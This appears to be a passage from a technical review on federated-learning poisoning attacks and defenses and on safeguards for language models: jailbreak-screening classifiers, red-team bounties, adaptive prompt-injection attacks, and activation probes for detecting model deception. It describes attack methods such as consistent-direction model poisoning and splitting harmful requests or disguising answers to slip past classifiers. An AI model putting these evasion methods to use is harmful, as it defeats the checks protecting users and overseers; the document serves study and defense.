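Krum, the median and the trimmed mean use data from only one round at a time. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) proved that every such rule has a weakness that better filtering within the round cannot remove.

Suppose that in every round about ten of 100 clients send 10 and the rest send 0. All of them may be honest, each with a one-in-ten chance per round of drawing examples that produce a 10, in which case the true gradient is 1. Or the same ten clients may be hostile and send 10 every time, in which case the true gradient is 0. A server that looks only at the current round's values cannot distinguish the two cases, so its rule must give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one. Further rounds add no information.

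In general, the error of such a rule never falls below the order of

δσ²/μ

where δ is the share of hostile clients, σ² the variance of an honest gradient, and μ the curvature of a bowl-shaped error function. The theorem covers any method that ignores which client sent which update, including Krum, Bulyan, the median and the trimmed mean.

A server that keeps records can tell the two cases apart. After a few hundred rounds, honest clients that take turns sending 10 all average about 1, while ten hostile clients average 10. This works only if the same clients are hostile in every round. If an attacker could control different clients in each round, the limit would apply to every method.

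*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) showed how much the accumulation of shifts across rounds matters in practice. The attack from *A Little Is Enough* shifts the honest average in nearly the same direction every round. When the researchers reversed the shift in every second round, successive shifts canceled and a model trained with the trimmed mean converged normally, even though each shift was as large as before.

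### Momentum and centered clipping

Karimireddy and colleagues use the history in a simple way. Instead of its latest gradient gᵢ, each client sends a running average called momentum:

mᵢ(t) = (1 − β) · gᵢ(t) + β · mᵢ(t−1)

With β = 0.99, this averages over roughly the last 100 gradients, which cancels most of the random noise but not a constant bias. In the example with 100 honest clients, the standard deviation of their values falls from 3 to about 0.2, so they all end up close to 1 and a group that stays at 10 stands out.

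The server combines the results by centered clipping. It starts from v, the combined update of the previous round, and computes

v(new) = v + (1/n) · Σ (mᵢ − v) · min(1, τ/‖mᵢ − v‖)

A client within distance τ of v counts in full, and a client farther away counts as if it were exactly τ away. One of n clients can therefore move the result by at most τ/n, and a hostile fraction δ of the clients can move it by at most δτ. The server excludes nobody, so honest clients with unusual data keep some influence.

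Karimireddy and colleagues proved that momentum combined with a suitable robust rule keeps the squared length of the gradient, averaged over T rounds, to at most the order of

√( (σ²/T) · (1/n + δ) )

Running a hundred times as many rounds reduces this bound to a tenth, so the error approaches zero instead of levelling off above it. The theorem assumes that all clients draw data from the same source and take part in every round, that the same clients are hostile throughout, and that the operator sets the step size and momentum as the proof requires. A phone that joins only a few rounds cannot build up a useful average.

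For centered clipping itself, the proof requires δ ≤ 0.1. If ρ² is the average squared distance between two honest vectors, the squared error after l clipping passes is at most

3 · (9.7δ)ˡ · (squared error of the starting point) + 4000 · δρ²

At δ = 0.1, the last term alone allows an error of 20ρ, where ρ is the typical distance between honest clients. Karimireddy and colleagues did not try to improve the constant, so the real error may be far smaller, but the theorem does not guarantee that.

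In their experiments, 5 of 25 clients were hostile, twice the share the proof allows, and centered clipping with momentum still brought CIFAR-10 accuracy close to its level without an attack. The attacks, none of which was designed to defeat centered clipping, were the one from *A Little Is Enough*, the small reversed gradients from *Fall of Empires* (with 11 hostile clients instead of 5), reversed signs and flipped labels.

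### An attack aimed at the clipping center

Özfatura and colleagues designed an attack on clipping, which keeps each client's vector within a distance τ of a reference vector v. Older attacks place the hostile vector near the current honest average, so its difference from v includes both the honest movement since the last round and the harmful shift, and clipping shrinks both. The new attack adds the harmful shift directly to v, so the attacker can use the full distance τ for harm. Any client can calculate v from two successive models and the step size.

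The shift is hard to notice because it is perpendicular to the previous update. In one setting, the cosine between the previous update and the hostile vectors averaged 0.77, compared with 0.2 for the honest average, so the honest clients looked more unusual than the attackers. Momentum even helps the attacker because it keeps the previous update steady, so successive shifts point the same way. Each shift that gets through also moves the center used for clipping in the next round.

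With 5 of 25 clients hostile and all 25 drawing data from the same source, the attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by nearly 35% at β = 0.99, the momentum setting that had looked safest. On CIFAR-100, a harder version with 100 classes, accuracy fell by about 40%.

This does not contradict the theorem, which gives no guarantee at a hostile share of 20%. At that share the factor 9.7δ is 1.94, so the first term of the bound grows with every clipping pass. The tests also used a single clipping pass and fixed values of β and τ, whereas the convergence proof adjusts the settings to the length of training and the number of attackers. The attack did overturn the experimental evidence that centered clipping works at 20%, which had come from tests against attacks built for other rules.

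Özfatura and colleagues' remedy splits the clients into groups and clips the groups one after another, using a new center each time so that attackers cannot predict it. The remedy nearly restored normal accuracy under the researchers' own attack. The other four attacks they tested were older, so nobody had yet designed an attack against the remedy.

### One direction for the whole of training

In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) built PoisonedFL, an attack that relies only on malicious updates adding up across rounds. They first measured how often Fang and colleagues' attack reverses itself. In roughly the first 1,000 rounds, the attack changed direction on about 10% of the parameters from one round to the next, and the model's error was high. Later the share rose above 40%, the malicious updates from successive rounds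 canceled out, and the model recovered.

In PoisonedFL, the attacker picks a random direction at the start and keeps it throughout. The direction is a list s of +1s and −1s, with one entry per parameter. In each round, every hostile client sends s with each entry multiplied by a positive number. The attacker then checks statistically whether the shared model has been moving along s. If it hasn't, the server is probably filtering the updates out, so the attacker makes them smaller. A random direction is enough because a model that moves far in almost any direction loses its accuracy. The attacker doesn't need any honest client's data or knowledge of the defense.

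According to Xie and colleagues, the attack broke eight defenses, including Multi-Krum, FLTrust and FLDetector, and in many cases reduced the model to random guessing. FLDetector flags clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, but the attack's updates are consistent. Xie and colleagues also tested a new detector that flags clients whose signs never change. Flipping a small random part of s in each round evaded it and weakened the attack only slightly.

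### Copying an honest client

When clients hold different data, an attacker can skew the model with updates that no detector can recognize as hostile by examining each one alone. In *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) had all hostile clients copy one honest client exactly. Every update then matches one from an honest client, but the model learns too much from the copied client and too little from the others.

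The table shows test accuracy under this attack with 5 of 25 clients hostile. It also shows accuracy in a separate test on handwritten digits, with no attackers, in which some digits were much rarer than others. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all updates.

| Rule | Copying, same data source | Copying, different data | No attacker, rare digits, different data |
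|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 93.2% | 92.7% | 98.8% |
| Krum | 90.4% | 37.3% | 89.9% |
| Median | 90.8% | 64.3% | 80.4% |
| Geometric median | 92.9% | 78.9% | 82.6% |
| Centered clipping | 93.2% | 91.5% | 98.8% |

Krum and the two medians favor whatever most clients have in common, so even without an attacker they gave too little weight to the rare digits. Karimireddy and colleagues reduce this problem with bucketing, in which the server randomly divides the updates into groups of s, averages each group, and applies the robust rule to the averages. This divides the variance of the honest inputs by s, but can multiply the share of contaminated inputs by up to s.

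### The error floor that different data impose

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, gave the definition of a robust rule that later work has adopted. A rule F is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any group S of n − f of them,

‖F(x₁, …, xₙ) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ · (average of ‖xᵢ − x̄_S‖² over S)

where x̄_S is the average of the group. The condition must hold for every group S because the server does not know which clients are honest. Unlike Krum's original guarantee, it does not require the noise to be small.

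No rule can have κ below f/(n − 2f). Suppose that one of five clients is hostile, and that four clients send 0 and one sends 1. If the hostile client sent the 1, the four honest clients agree and the rule must return 0. The rule must therefore also return 0 if the hostile client sent one of the zeros, because its inputs are the same. In that case the honest values are 0, 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 1/4 and a variance of 3/16. Returning 0 gives a squared error of 1/16, which is a third of the variance, so κ must be at least 1/3. This equals f/(n − 2f) for n = 5 and f = 1.

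Let G² be an upper limit on how much honest clients' full gradients vary around their average because their data differ. Allouah and colleagues show that gradient descent using a rule with coefficient κ reaches a model whose squared gradient is at most 4κG², plus a term that disappears as training continues. No method can guarantee a squared gradient below the order of (f/n) · G². If 20% of clients are hostile, this floor is of the order of 0.2G², and more rounds or larger batches do not lower it.

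For some rules, κ is well above the lowest possible value. With 100 clients, 10 of them hostile, κ is about 0.14 for the trimmed mean, 1.1 for Krum and 1.3 for the median, ignoring constant factors. With only one hostile client, it falls to 0.01 for the trimmed mean but stays at about 1 for the other two, because they discard so much information from honest clients. Allouah and colleagues fix this with nearest neighbor mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its n − f nearest updates, including itself, before the server applies the rule. Krum and the median then achieve the best possible order of error.

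Real losses are still possible. In the experiment by González and colleagues, the trimmed mean, combined with this mixing and with clipping, did well against one attack and badly against two others. The experiment had ten honest and two hostile clients, and their data were very different.

Different data also lower the number of attackers that any method can tolerate. A fixed limit G² is often unrealistic, because honest gradients may move further apart as the model gets worse. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, let the permitted variance grow to G² + B²‖∇L‖², where ∇L is the average honest gradient. They prove that no method works unless

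f/n < 1/(2 + B²)

For B = 0 this is the familiar honest majority. For B² = 1 the limit is a third, and for B² = 3 it is a fifth. Below the limit, the error for strongly convex functions is still at least

(1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

The proof uses two groups of f clients whose data are best fit by different models. The remaining clients' data are best fit by the same model as the second group's, but their error rises more slowly as the model moves away from that fit. The server would receive the same messages whichever group was hostile, so any model it chooses has a large error in at least one of the two cases. The floor disappears when G = 0, for example if one model fits every client's data perfectly.

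### What the 2026 proof says about Multi-Krum

An upper limit on κ can be loose, so comparing two published limits may rank the rules wrongly. Bareilles and colleagues therefore define κ* as the smallest κ that works for a given rule, and enclose it between two bounds. For Multi-Krum with m = n − f and n > 3f,

4f/(n − 2f) ≤ κ* ≤ ((n − f)/(n − 2f)) · ( √((n − 2f)/(n − f)) + √(2f/(n − f)) + f/(n − f) )²

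With 100 clients and 10 hostile, κ* lies between 0.5 and about 2.6 for Multi-Krum and between about 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. The ranges overlap, so the bounds support the common preference for Multi-Krum without proving it better in this case. Multi-Krum is not optimal, because its lower bound is four times the minimum for any rule. Its upper bound stays near 1 when attackers become very rare, so the proof does not show whether Multi-Krum then approaches plain averaging in quality.

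### Voting across groups of clients

All of these results bound an error in the gradient or the combined update, but they don't show how that error affects the model's answers. *FLCert* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a guarantee about the answers. It divides the clients into groups, trains a separate model for each group, and has the models vote on each input.

Suppose 100 groups with no client in common each train a model, and without an attack 80 models answer "cat" and 20 answer "dog". A hostile client can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can change at most one vote. With 29 hostile clients, the vote is at worst 51 to 49, and the answer is still "cat" whatever the attackers send. The guarantee therefore covers backdoors and attacks nobody anticipated, as long as the original majority for that input was large enough.

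The number of groups limits how many attackers the defense can tolerate. Even when the vote is unanimous, the guarantee fails once half the groups contain an attacker. In a network of a billion phones, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, so a guarantee against that many attackers would need more than 200,000 separately trained models. Each model is also trained on data from fewer clients. In a comparison by Shejwalkar and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients and no attack, an earlier voting defense of this kind reached 74.2% accuracy, compared with 86.6% for plain averaging.

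### A quarter of a billion phones

Research on new defenses still assumes that a very large share of clients are attackers. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, learn how much weight to give each client while training the model, and report good results with 40% of clients hostile. Their method is for small groups of organizations. Its proved error bound includes terms that come from differences between clients, and larger batches do not remove those terms.

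Shejwalkar and colleagues consider such numbers absurd for services that run on phones. An attacker would need 250 million phones to control a quarter of Gboard's clients, and buying them at about $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker would also have to break into the phones, avoid detection and keep up with a frequently changing app. Someone with that much access could earn more from bank fraud or ransomware. Two of the four researchers worked at Google, which runs Gboard, and the team based its realistic limits partly on discussions with experts in the field.

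They tested plain averaging at those limits. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records.

| Dataset | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Elsewhere in the paper, the FEMNIST figures are different. Accuracy without an attack is 82.3%, and data poisoning lowers it by about 5 points and model poisoning by about 2.

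Averaging stays accurate because the server selects few clients per round. If 0.01% of clients are hostile and 50 take part, a round includes a hostile client only about 0.5% of the time. With 5,000 phones per round, the upper end of the usual range, about 39% of rounds would include one. The result for model poisoning is also weaker than it looks, because Shejwalkar and colleagues score each run by the highest accuracy the model reaches. They note that selecting a single attacker stops all further learning, because the attacker can send an enormous vector. The last column therefore largely reflects how far training got before the server first selected a hostile client. An operator would have to notice the collapse and return to an earlier model.

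### Norm bounding

A limit on the length of each update removes this danger. Norm bounding replaces an update u with

u · min(1, τ/‖u‖)

and then takes the plain average. In the example with five clients, a limit of 1.1 turns the hostile −54 into −1.1, and the average becomes 0.58 instead of −10. With 990 honest clients sending 1 and ten hostile ones sending −1.1, it is 0.98. In a real model the honest updates point in various directions and partly cancel, so hostile updates that all agree can have more influence than this suggests.

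Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the defense with attacks adapted to it. The attacker trains the model to do worse on honest data, then scales the resulting update to exactly the permitted length. With 1% of clients hostile, a hundred times the realistic limit for model poisoning, the model lost less than one point of accuracy in most settings under each of norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

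They also tested whether damage builds up slowly by running the strongest model-poisoning attack for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients hostile. Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5 points. The more elaborate rules therefore have some advantage over long runs, but not at every share of hostile clients. With 10% hostile on FEMNIST, the trimmed mean lost more than norm bounding.

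Norm bounding requires about as much server computation as averaging, whereas Multi-Krum's computation grows with the square of the number of clients. In the CIFAR-10 comparison with 1,000 clients and no attackers, norm bounding matched plain averaging at 86.6% accuracy, while Bulyan reached 81.1% and Krum 46.9%. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that limiting how many examples each client may contribute was also highly effective against data poisoning.

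The theory also supports this, since the floor (f/n) · G² is 2,000 times lower when 0.01% of clients are hostile than when 20% are. But Shejwalkar and colleagues note that existing guarantees do not cover a server that selects a small random fraction of its clients each round, so the evidence for phone networks remains experimental.

### Where the realistic numbers stop helping

The experiments cover only attacks that lower accuracy on all inputs. Under plain averaging, Bagdasaryan and colleagues' backdoor in a word predictor worked half the time with 8 hostile participants among 80,000, or 0.01%. Wang and colleagues' backdoors in rare inputs got past norm bounding, which limits update length, but their attacker took part once every ten rounds. With 0.01% of clients hostile and 50 selected per round, an attacker would take part about once every 200 rounds. Neither test establishes whether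 norm bounding stops backdoors at realistic attacker numbers.

The low numbers also depend on keeping out fake clients. Xie and colleagues, who designed PoisonedFL, assume that an attacker simulates phones on a laptop instead of breaking into real ones. The test that motivated their attack had one fake client for every five genuine ones. Shejwalkar and colleagues assume that the operator can verify devices, and argue that a company facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem first. If verification fails, the cost of buying phones no longer limits the attacker.

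Small consortia have at most about 100 members, all of whom take part in every round, so a single hostile member in a consortium of ten makes up 10% of the participants. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning by a small share of the members' customers had no effect in this setting, even under plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning in a consortium because they considered it unlikely. If one member in ten did turn hostile, the error floor would be a thousand times higher than if 0.01% were hostile.

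## 2025–2026: Classifiers that screen prompts and answers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to give help it normally refuses, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. Safety training blocks many jailbreaks but not all, so some companies add separate classifiers that screen the conversation and can cut it off.

The best-documented case comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) set out to stop universal jailbreaks, single strategies that work on the great majority of harmful questions in a field. They reasoned that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need detailed, reliable answers to many questions in a row, so a defense can let some harmful answers through and still succeed.

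### From a written policy to a threshold

The process starts with a written policy, the "constitution", which lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the chemical weapons policy, for example, explaining high-school chemistry is permitted and purifying restricted chemicals is forbidden. The developers then proceed as follows:

1. A language model without safety training writes questions and answers for every category in the policy.
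2. Software varies these examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also invents new attacks from descriptions of old ones.
3. The developers train a language model on the results, together with a pool of harmless text, to score text for harm.
4. They choose a threshold above which the system blocks the conversation.

If a new threat appears, they can edit the policy and generate new training data.

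Anthropic's first system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. Users see an answer while the model is still writing it, so the second classifier computes a new score zₜ after every token (a word or part of a word). In training, it turns these scores into an estimate that the complete answer will be harmful:

pₜ = (1 − ω) · σ(zₜ) + ω · max(σ(z₁), …, σ(zₜ))

Here σ converts a score into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. Using the maximum matches deployment, where a single high score ends the answer permanently. But the maximum passes the training signal only to the highest-scoring token, which can make training unstable, so Sharma and colleagues phase the maximum in.

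For a later version of the system, the developers tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks in their own collection while staying within limits on false positives. One limit was 0.5 percentage points of extra refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. Both the training and the thresholds therefore depended on attacks that the developers could list or generate.

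### Ten questions and a $15,000 prize

Sharma and colleagues then paid people to attack a prototype. They invited 405 people, and about 183 actively took part over two months. The top prize of $15,000 was for a jailbreak that got the protected model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer counted if an automatic grader gave it at least half the score of a typical answer from a model without safeguards. The attackers received a description of the defense and, for most of the program, one retry after learning which of their answers had passed.

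None of the 113 reports that participants submitted answered all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the estimate relies partly on self-reported figures and may be too high.

Attackers found it easier to get single questions answered. As a group, they got past the defense on every question, in four reports for the most resistant question and more than 30 for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues think that many of these attackers succeeded by exploiting the grader, for instance with very long answers that collected points but were less useful than an unguarded model's. When the researchers counted only answers as detailed as the unguarded model's, no participant got more than six questions answered, even across all of their reports.

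The prototype achieved this but refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues therefore built an improved version with a narrower policy that covered only chemical weapons. It raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. In a static evaluation on machine-generated jailbreaks, it cut the success rate from 86% to below 5%. Human attackers had worked only on the prototype, so the published evidence did not show whether the more practical version could also withstand them.

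### The public challenge

Anthropic put a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet online from February 3 to 10, 2025, and invited anyone to try to get it to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's web page for the project, reports that 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

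The prototype had survived more estimated hours of attack than this, so hours alone are a poor measure of security. Its very high refusal rate probably helped. The public challenge also gave attackers faster feedback, because an automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough. Anthropic notes that a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged during the challenge, whereas in normal operation it could investigate users who keep triggering them and retrain the classifiers on new attacks.

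### The 2026 successor

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported further attacks on the design with separate classifiers for prompts and answers. Attackers spread a harmful request across harmless-looking text, or got the model to answer in disguised language that made sense only alongside the prompt. The new system therefore uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the prompt.

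Running a large classifier on all traffic takes a lot of compute, so Cunningham and colleagues added a lightweight first stage that passes only suspicious conversations to a more accurate second stage. In the final version, the first stage is a probe on the protected model's activations. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system decides those cases by a weighted average of the two scores, 55% from the probe and 45% from the classifier.

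Cunningham and colleagues had paid attackers test each design on eight questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model gave, and as a universal jailbreak if it got the model to answer all eight.

| Design | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Of these, universal | Ordinary traffic refused | Relative computing cost |
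|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

Good evidence shows that the final system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. Its refusal rate was measured on a month of real traffic.

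The evidence for greater robustness is weaker. Testers attacked the final system for about 1,736 hours and found one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, the lowest rate in the table. But if the system were as weak as the oldest design, that many attempts would have found about 3.7 vulnerabilities on average. Assuming attempts are independent, they would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payment rules also changed between tests.

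A zero in the table reflects only what participants in the bounty program found. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Some jailbreaks also make the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions under normal conditions, but only 32.3% and 49% when Cunningham and colleagues wrapped the questions in two of the attacks. The difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggests that attackers could find methods that weaken the model less.

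### Twelve defenses under adaptive attack

Anthropic let people attack its classifiers before claiming they were robust. Many designers of defenses for language models had tested only against fixed lists of old attacks, or against general-purpose attack programs given little computing power. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defenses, each with a method suited to it.

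Some of the twelve defenses are meant to stop jailbreaks, and others prompt injections, which are instructions that an outsider hides in material the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. In each automated attack, a program repeatedly proposes prompts, sends them to the defended system, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better prompts. Nasr and colleagues used three such programs, one based on gradients, one on reinforcement learning and one on an evolutionary search in which a language model rewrites the most promising prompts.

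| Type of defense | Defenses tested | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for the first two, 98% for RPO |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
| A separate filter | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | Above 90% for the first three, 71% for PIGuard |
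| A secret that the attacker is not supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

The original evaluations had mostly reported attack success rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, let through 2% of the fixed attacks in a standard test suite for agents and 96% of the adaptive ones in the same setting. Keeping MELON's design secret gave only limited protection, since the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of how MELON worked and 95% of the time once the attacker had its description and code.

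More than 500 people also attacked the defenses in an online competition and succeeded in every scenario. On a selected subset, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human participants 100%, although this compares one program with the combined efforts of all the participants.

Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power, so these results don't show that such attacks can succeed with little. When they attacked the filters, they also gave the search program each filter's confidence score, which a company doesn't have to reveal to its users. They consider filters limited but useful against unsophisticated attackers.

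Constitutional Classifiers were not among the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues tested. Three of the four filters were small classifiers trained on mixtures of harmless prompts and known attacks, and the fourth was a proprietary Google product. Nasr and colleagues count an attack as successful when it works in the case at hand, while Sharma and colleagues looked for one strategy that works on nearly every question. When each question is counted separately, the attackers of Anthropic's prototype also together succeeded on every one.

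### What an attacker learns from a refusal

An attacker who fails can study the response and try again. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much this helps. In each of its 21 scenarios, a defending model performs a task, such as reviewing a paper or answering support tickets, while an attacking model controls part of the text the defending model reads. A program checks whether the defending model has broken a rule, for instance by revealing a password.

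Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 945 contests of up to 15 rounds. The attacker remembered its earlier attempts and the responses to them, while the defender started afresh each round. Attackers succeeded in the first round in 0% to 1% of contests, depending on the defender. By the fifteenth round they had succeeded in 7.9% of contests against Claude, 9.5% against GPT and 16.8% against Gemini, and the totals were still rising.

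Jain and colleagues ran a control on three scenarios because having fifteen tries instead of one helps even an attacker who learns nothing. With the same number of tries, attackers who could see their earlier attempts won 13 of 36 contests, while those who could not won none of 36. In a separate comparison, giving the defender a memory as well cut the attackers' success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%.

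When the researchers replayed successful attack sequences, 67.2% worked again on the original model but only 11.8% worked on a different one. A fixed list of attacks collected from one model can therefore make another look much safer than it is.

Jain and colleagues revised their scenarios during development so that attacks could succeed over several rounds, which probably widened the gap between the first round and the fifteenth. The defenders were also models without a separate classifier, so the benchmark is better evidence about how to test a defense than about how well screening works.

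### Two models that held

The strongest evidence in favor of current safeguards comes from FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group that ran the same attacks on four leading models in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) broke known jailbreaks into 67 building blocks, which can form more than 100 million combinations. They tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced attacker. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of 72 harmful requests in one of five fields, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks.

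| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,200 |

The attacks were identical, so the choice of model made a large difference for an attacker relying on publicly known tricks. The earlier Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 also had no universal jailbreaks. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defenses, including classifiers on prompts and answers.

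"Held" has a narrow meaning here, however, because the evaluation was broad but static. FAR.AI sent the attacks through the ordinary programming interface as chat messages, some with scripted follow-ups, and chose all 1,500 combinations without regard to how any particular model responded. Timm and colleagues left out attacks that repeatedly query the target and adjust to its answers, because running them at this scale would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models.

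The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound, not money anyone spent. If 1,000 random draws produce no success, the share of working combinations is probably below 0.3%, because at that share all 1,000 draws would fail only about 5% of the time. An attacker drawing at random would then need at least about 330 tries on average, and the bound is the estimated price of testing that many. But 0.3% of 100 million combinations is 300,000, so the random test alone could not rule out nearly 300,000 working jailbreaks. The bound also doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each refusal.

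The automatic grader adds some uncertainty because, in a check against human judgments, it missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks overall and 33% of those in biology. If the misses were spread evenly, a combination would have to work on about 98% of requests for the grader to record 75%, and in biology even one that worked on every request would score below 75%. The misses can't have been spread quite that evenly, because the same test found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in the older Grok 4.3. Still, they may partly explain why random search found none for biology in Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. Timm and colleagues argue that the grader's errors don't change the ranking of the models, which seems right given the size of the gap. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the result as a floor, "not a clean bill of health".

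An attack of the kind that FAR.AI left out already existed. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced that a fully automated method had found universal jailbreaks for Constitutional Classifiers and defeated OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. The only feedback the method used was whether each input was blocked. These systems were earlier than the two that withstood attack in July, so the result doesn't establish that either of those would fail.

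Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, lists the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds against newer models. In November 2026, the chance for GPT-6.2 Astra was 1.4% on chemical weapons, and for Gemini 4 Neon it was 5.7% on chemical weapons and 6.2% on biological weapons. These figures are for individual breaks, so they are not comparable with FAR.AI's universal jailbreaks. At 1.4% per attempt, 50 independent attempts would succeed at least once about half the time, unless the AI company noticed the failed attempts and closed the account first.

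## 2024–2026: Probes and monitors that watch the model itself

Text classifiers screen the messages between a user and a model. They may miss misconduct by the model itself, such as a deliberately false answer that looks harmless. Developers therefore also train probes on the model's activations and run monitors on its reasoning and actions.

### Building a linear probe

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it computes a vector h, usually of several thousand numbers, for every token. A linear probe turns h into a single score. Building one takes four steps:

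1. Developers collect example texts and label each one harmful or harmless. They run the model on every text and record h at one layer, often averaged over the tokens.
2. They fit a vector of weights w and a constant b. With p = σ(w·h + b), where σ converts a score into a probability, the fit minimizes the sum of −log p over the harmful examples and −log(1 − p) over the harmless ones.
3. For a new text, the probe computes the score s = w·h + b.
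4. The developers score a separate set of harmless texts and choose the threshold from the results. With 1,000 harmless texts and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score.

Suppose h has only two entries, (2, 1), with w = (1.5, −1) and b = −0.5. The score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, and p is about 82%. The threshold is the tenth-highest score among the harmless texts. If that score was 2, the text passes even though p is above one half.

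A linear probe separates flagged from unflagged activations with a flat boundary, so it needs harmful and harmless activations to lie mostly on opposite sides, a form of geometric separation. Its main advantage is that it takes little extra computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) estimate that their probes use about a millionth as much computation as language-model monitors with similar accuracy.

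### Ten harmful interactions in a million

Suppose a service handles one million interactions, ten of them harmful, and its probe has a false positive rate of 1%. The probe flags about 10,000 of the 999,990 harmless interactions. Even if it catches all ten harmful ones, only about one alarm in a thousand is real. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each alarm needs more than 800 hours to check them all.

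For half of the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, and few test sets are large enough to confirm such a rate. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the minimum size. If an operator sets the threshold at the highest score among m independent harmless examples, the chance that the true false positive rate exceeds α is at most (1 − α)ᵐ. Keeping that chance below δ requires

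m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, the operator needs 59 harmless examples to confirm a false positive rate of 5%, 299 for 1%, and about 300,000 for 0.001%. A threshold confirmed this way may still catch very few harmful cases.

The usual remedy is a two-stage system like Anthropic's. If the second stage wrongly flags 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, 100 remain. But the two stages may make mistakes on the same texts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that a Gemini model instructed to detect cyberattack requests flagged 14% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks. A first-stage probe is likely to send many such questions to the second stage.

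### Deception probes and staged lies

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the best-known probe for deception. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Goldowsky-Dill's team told the model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one. They then inserted the same short factual statement as the model's answer in both cases, so the training set contains no lies that the model chose to tell. They also ignored the last five tokens, so the probe may see only "The blue whale is the", before the text reveals whether the statement is true. Because the words are identical in both cases, the probe has to learn what the instruction changed inside the model.

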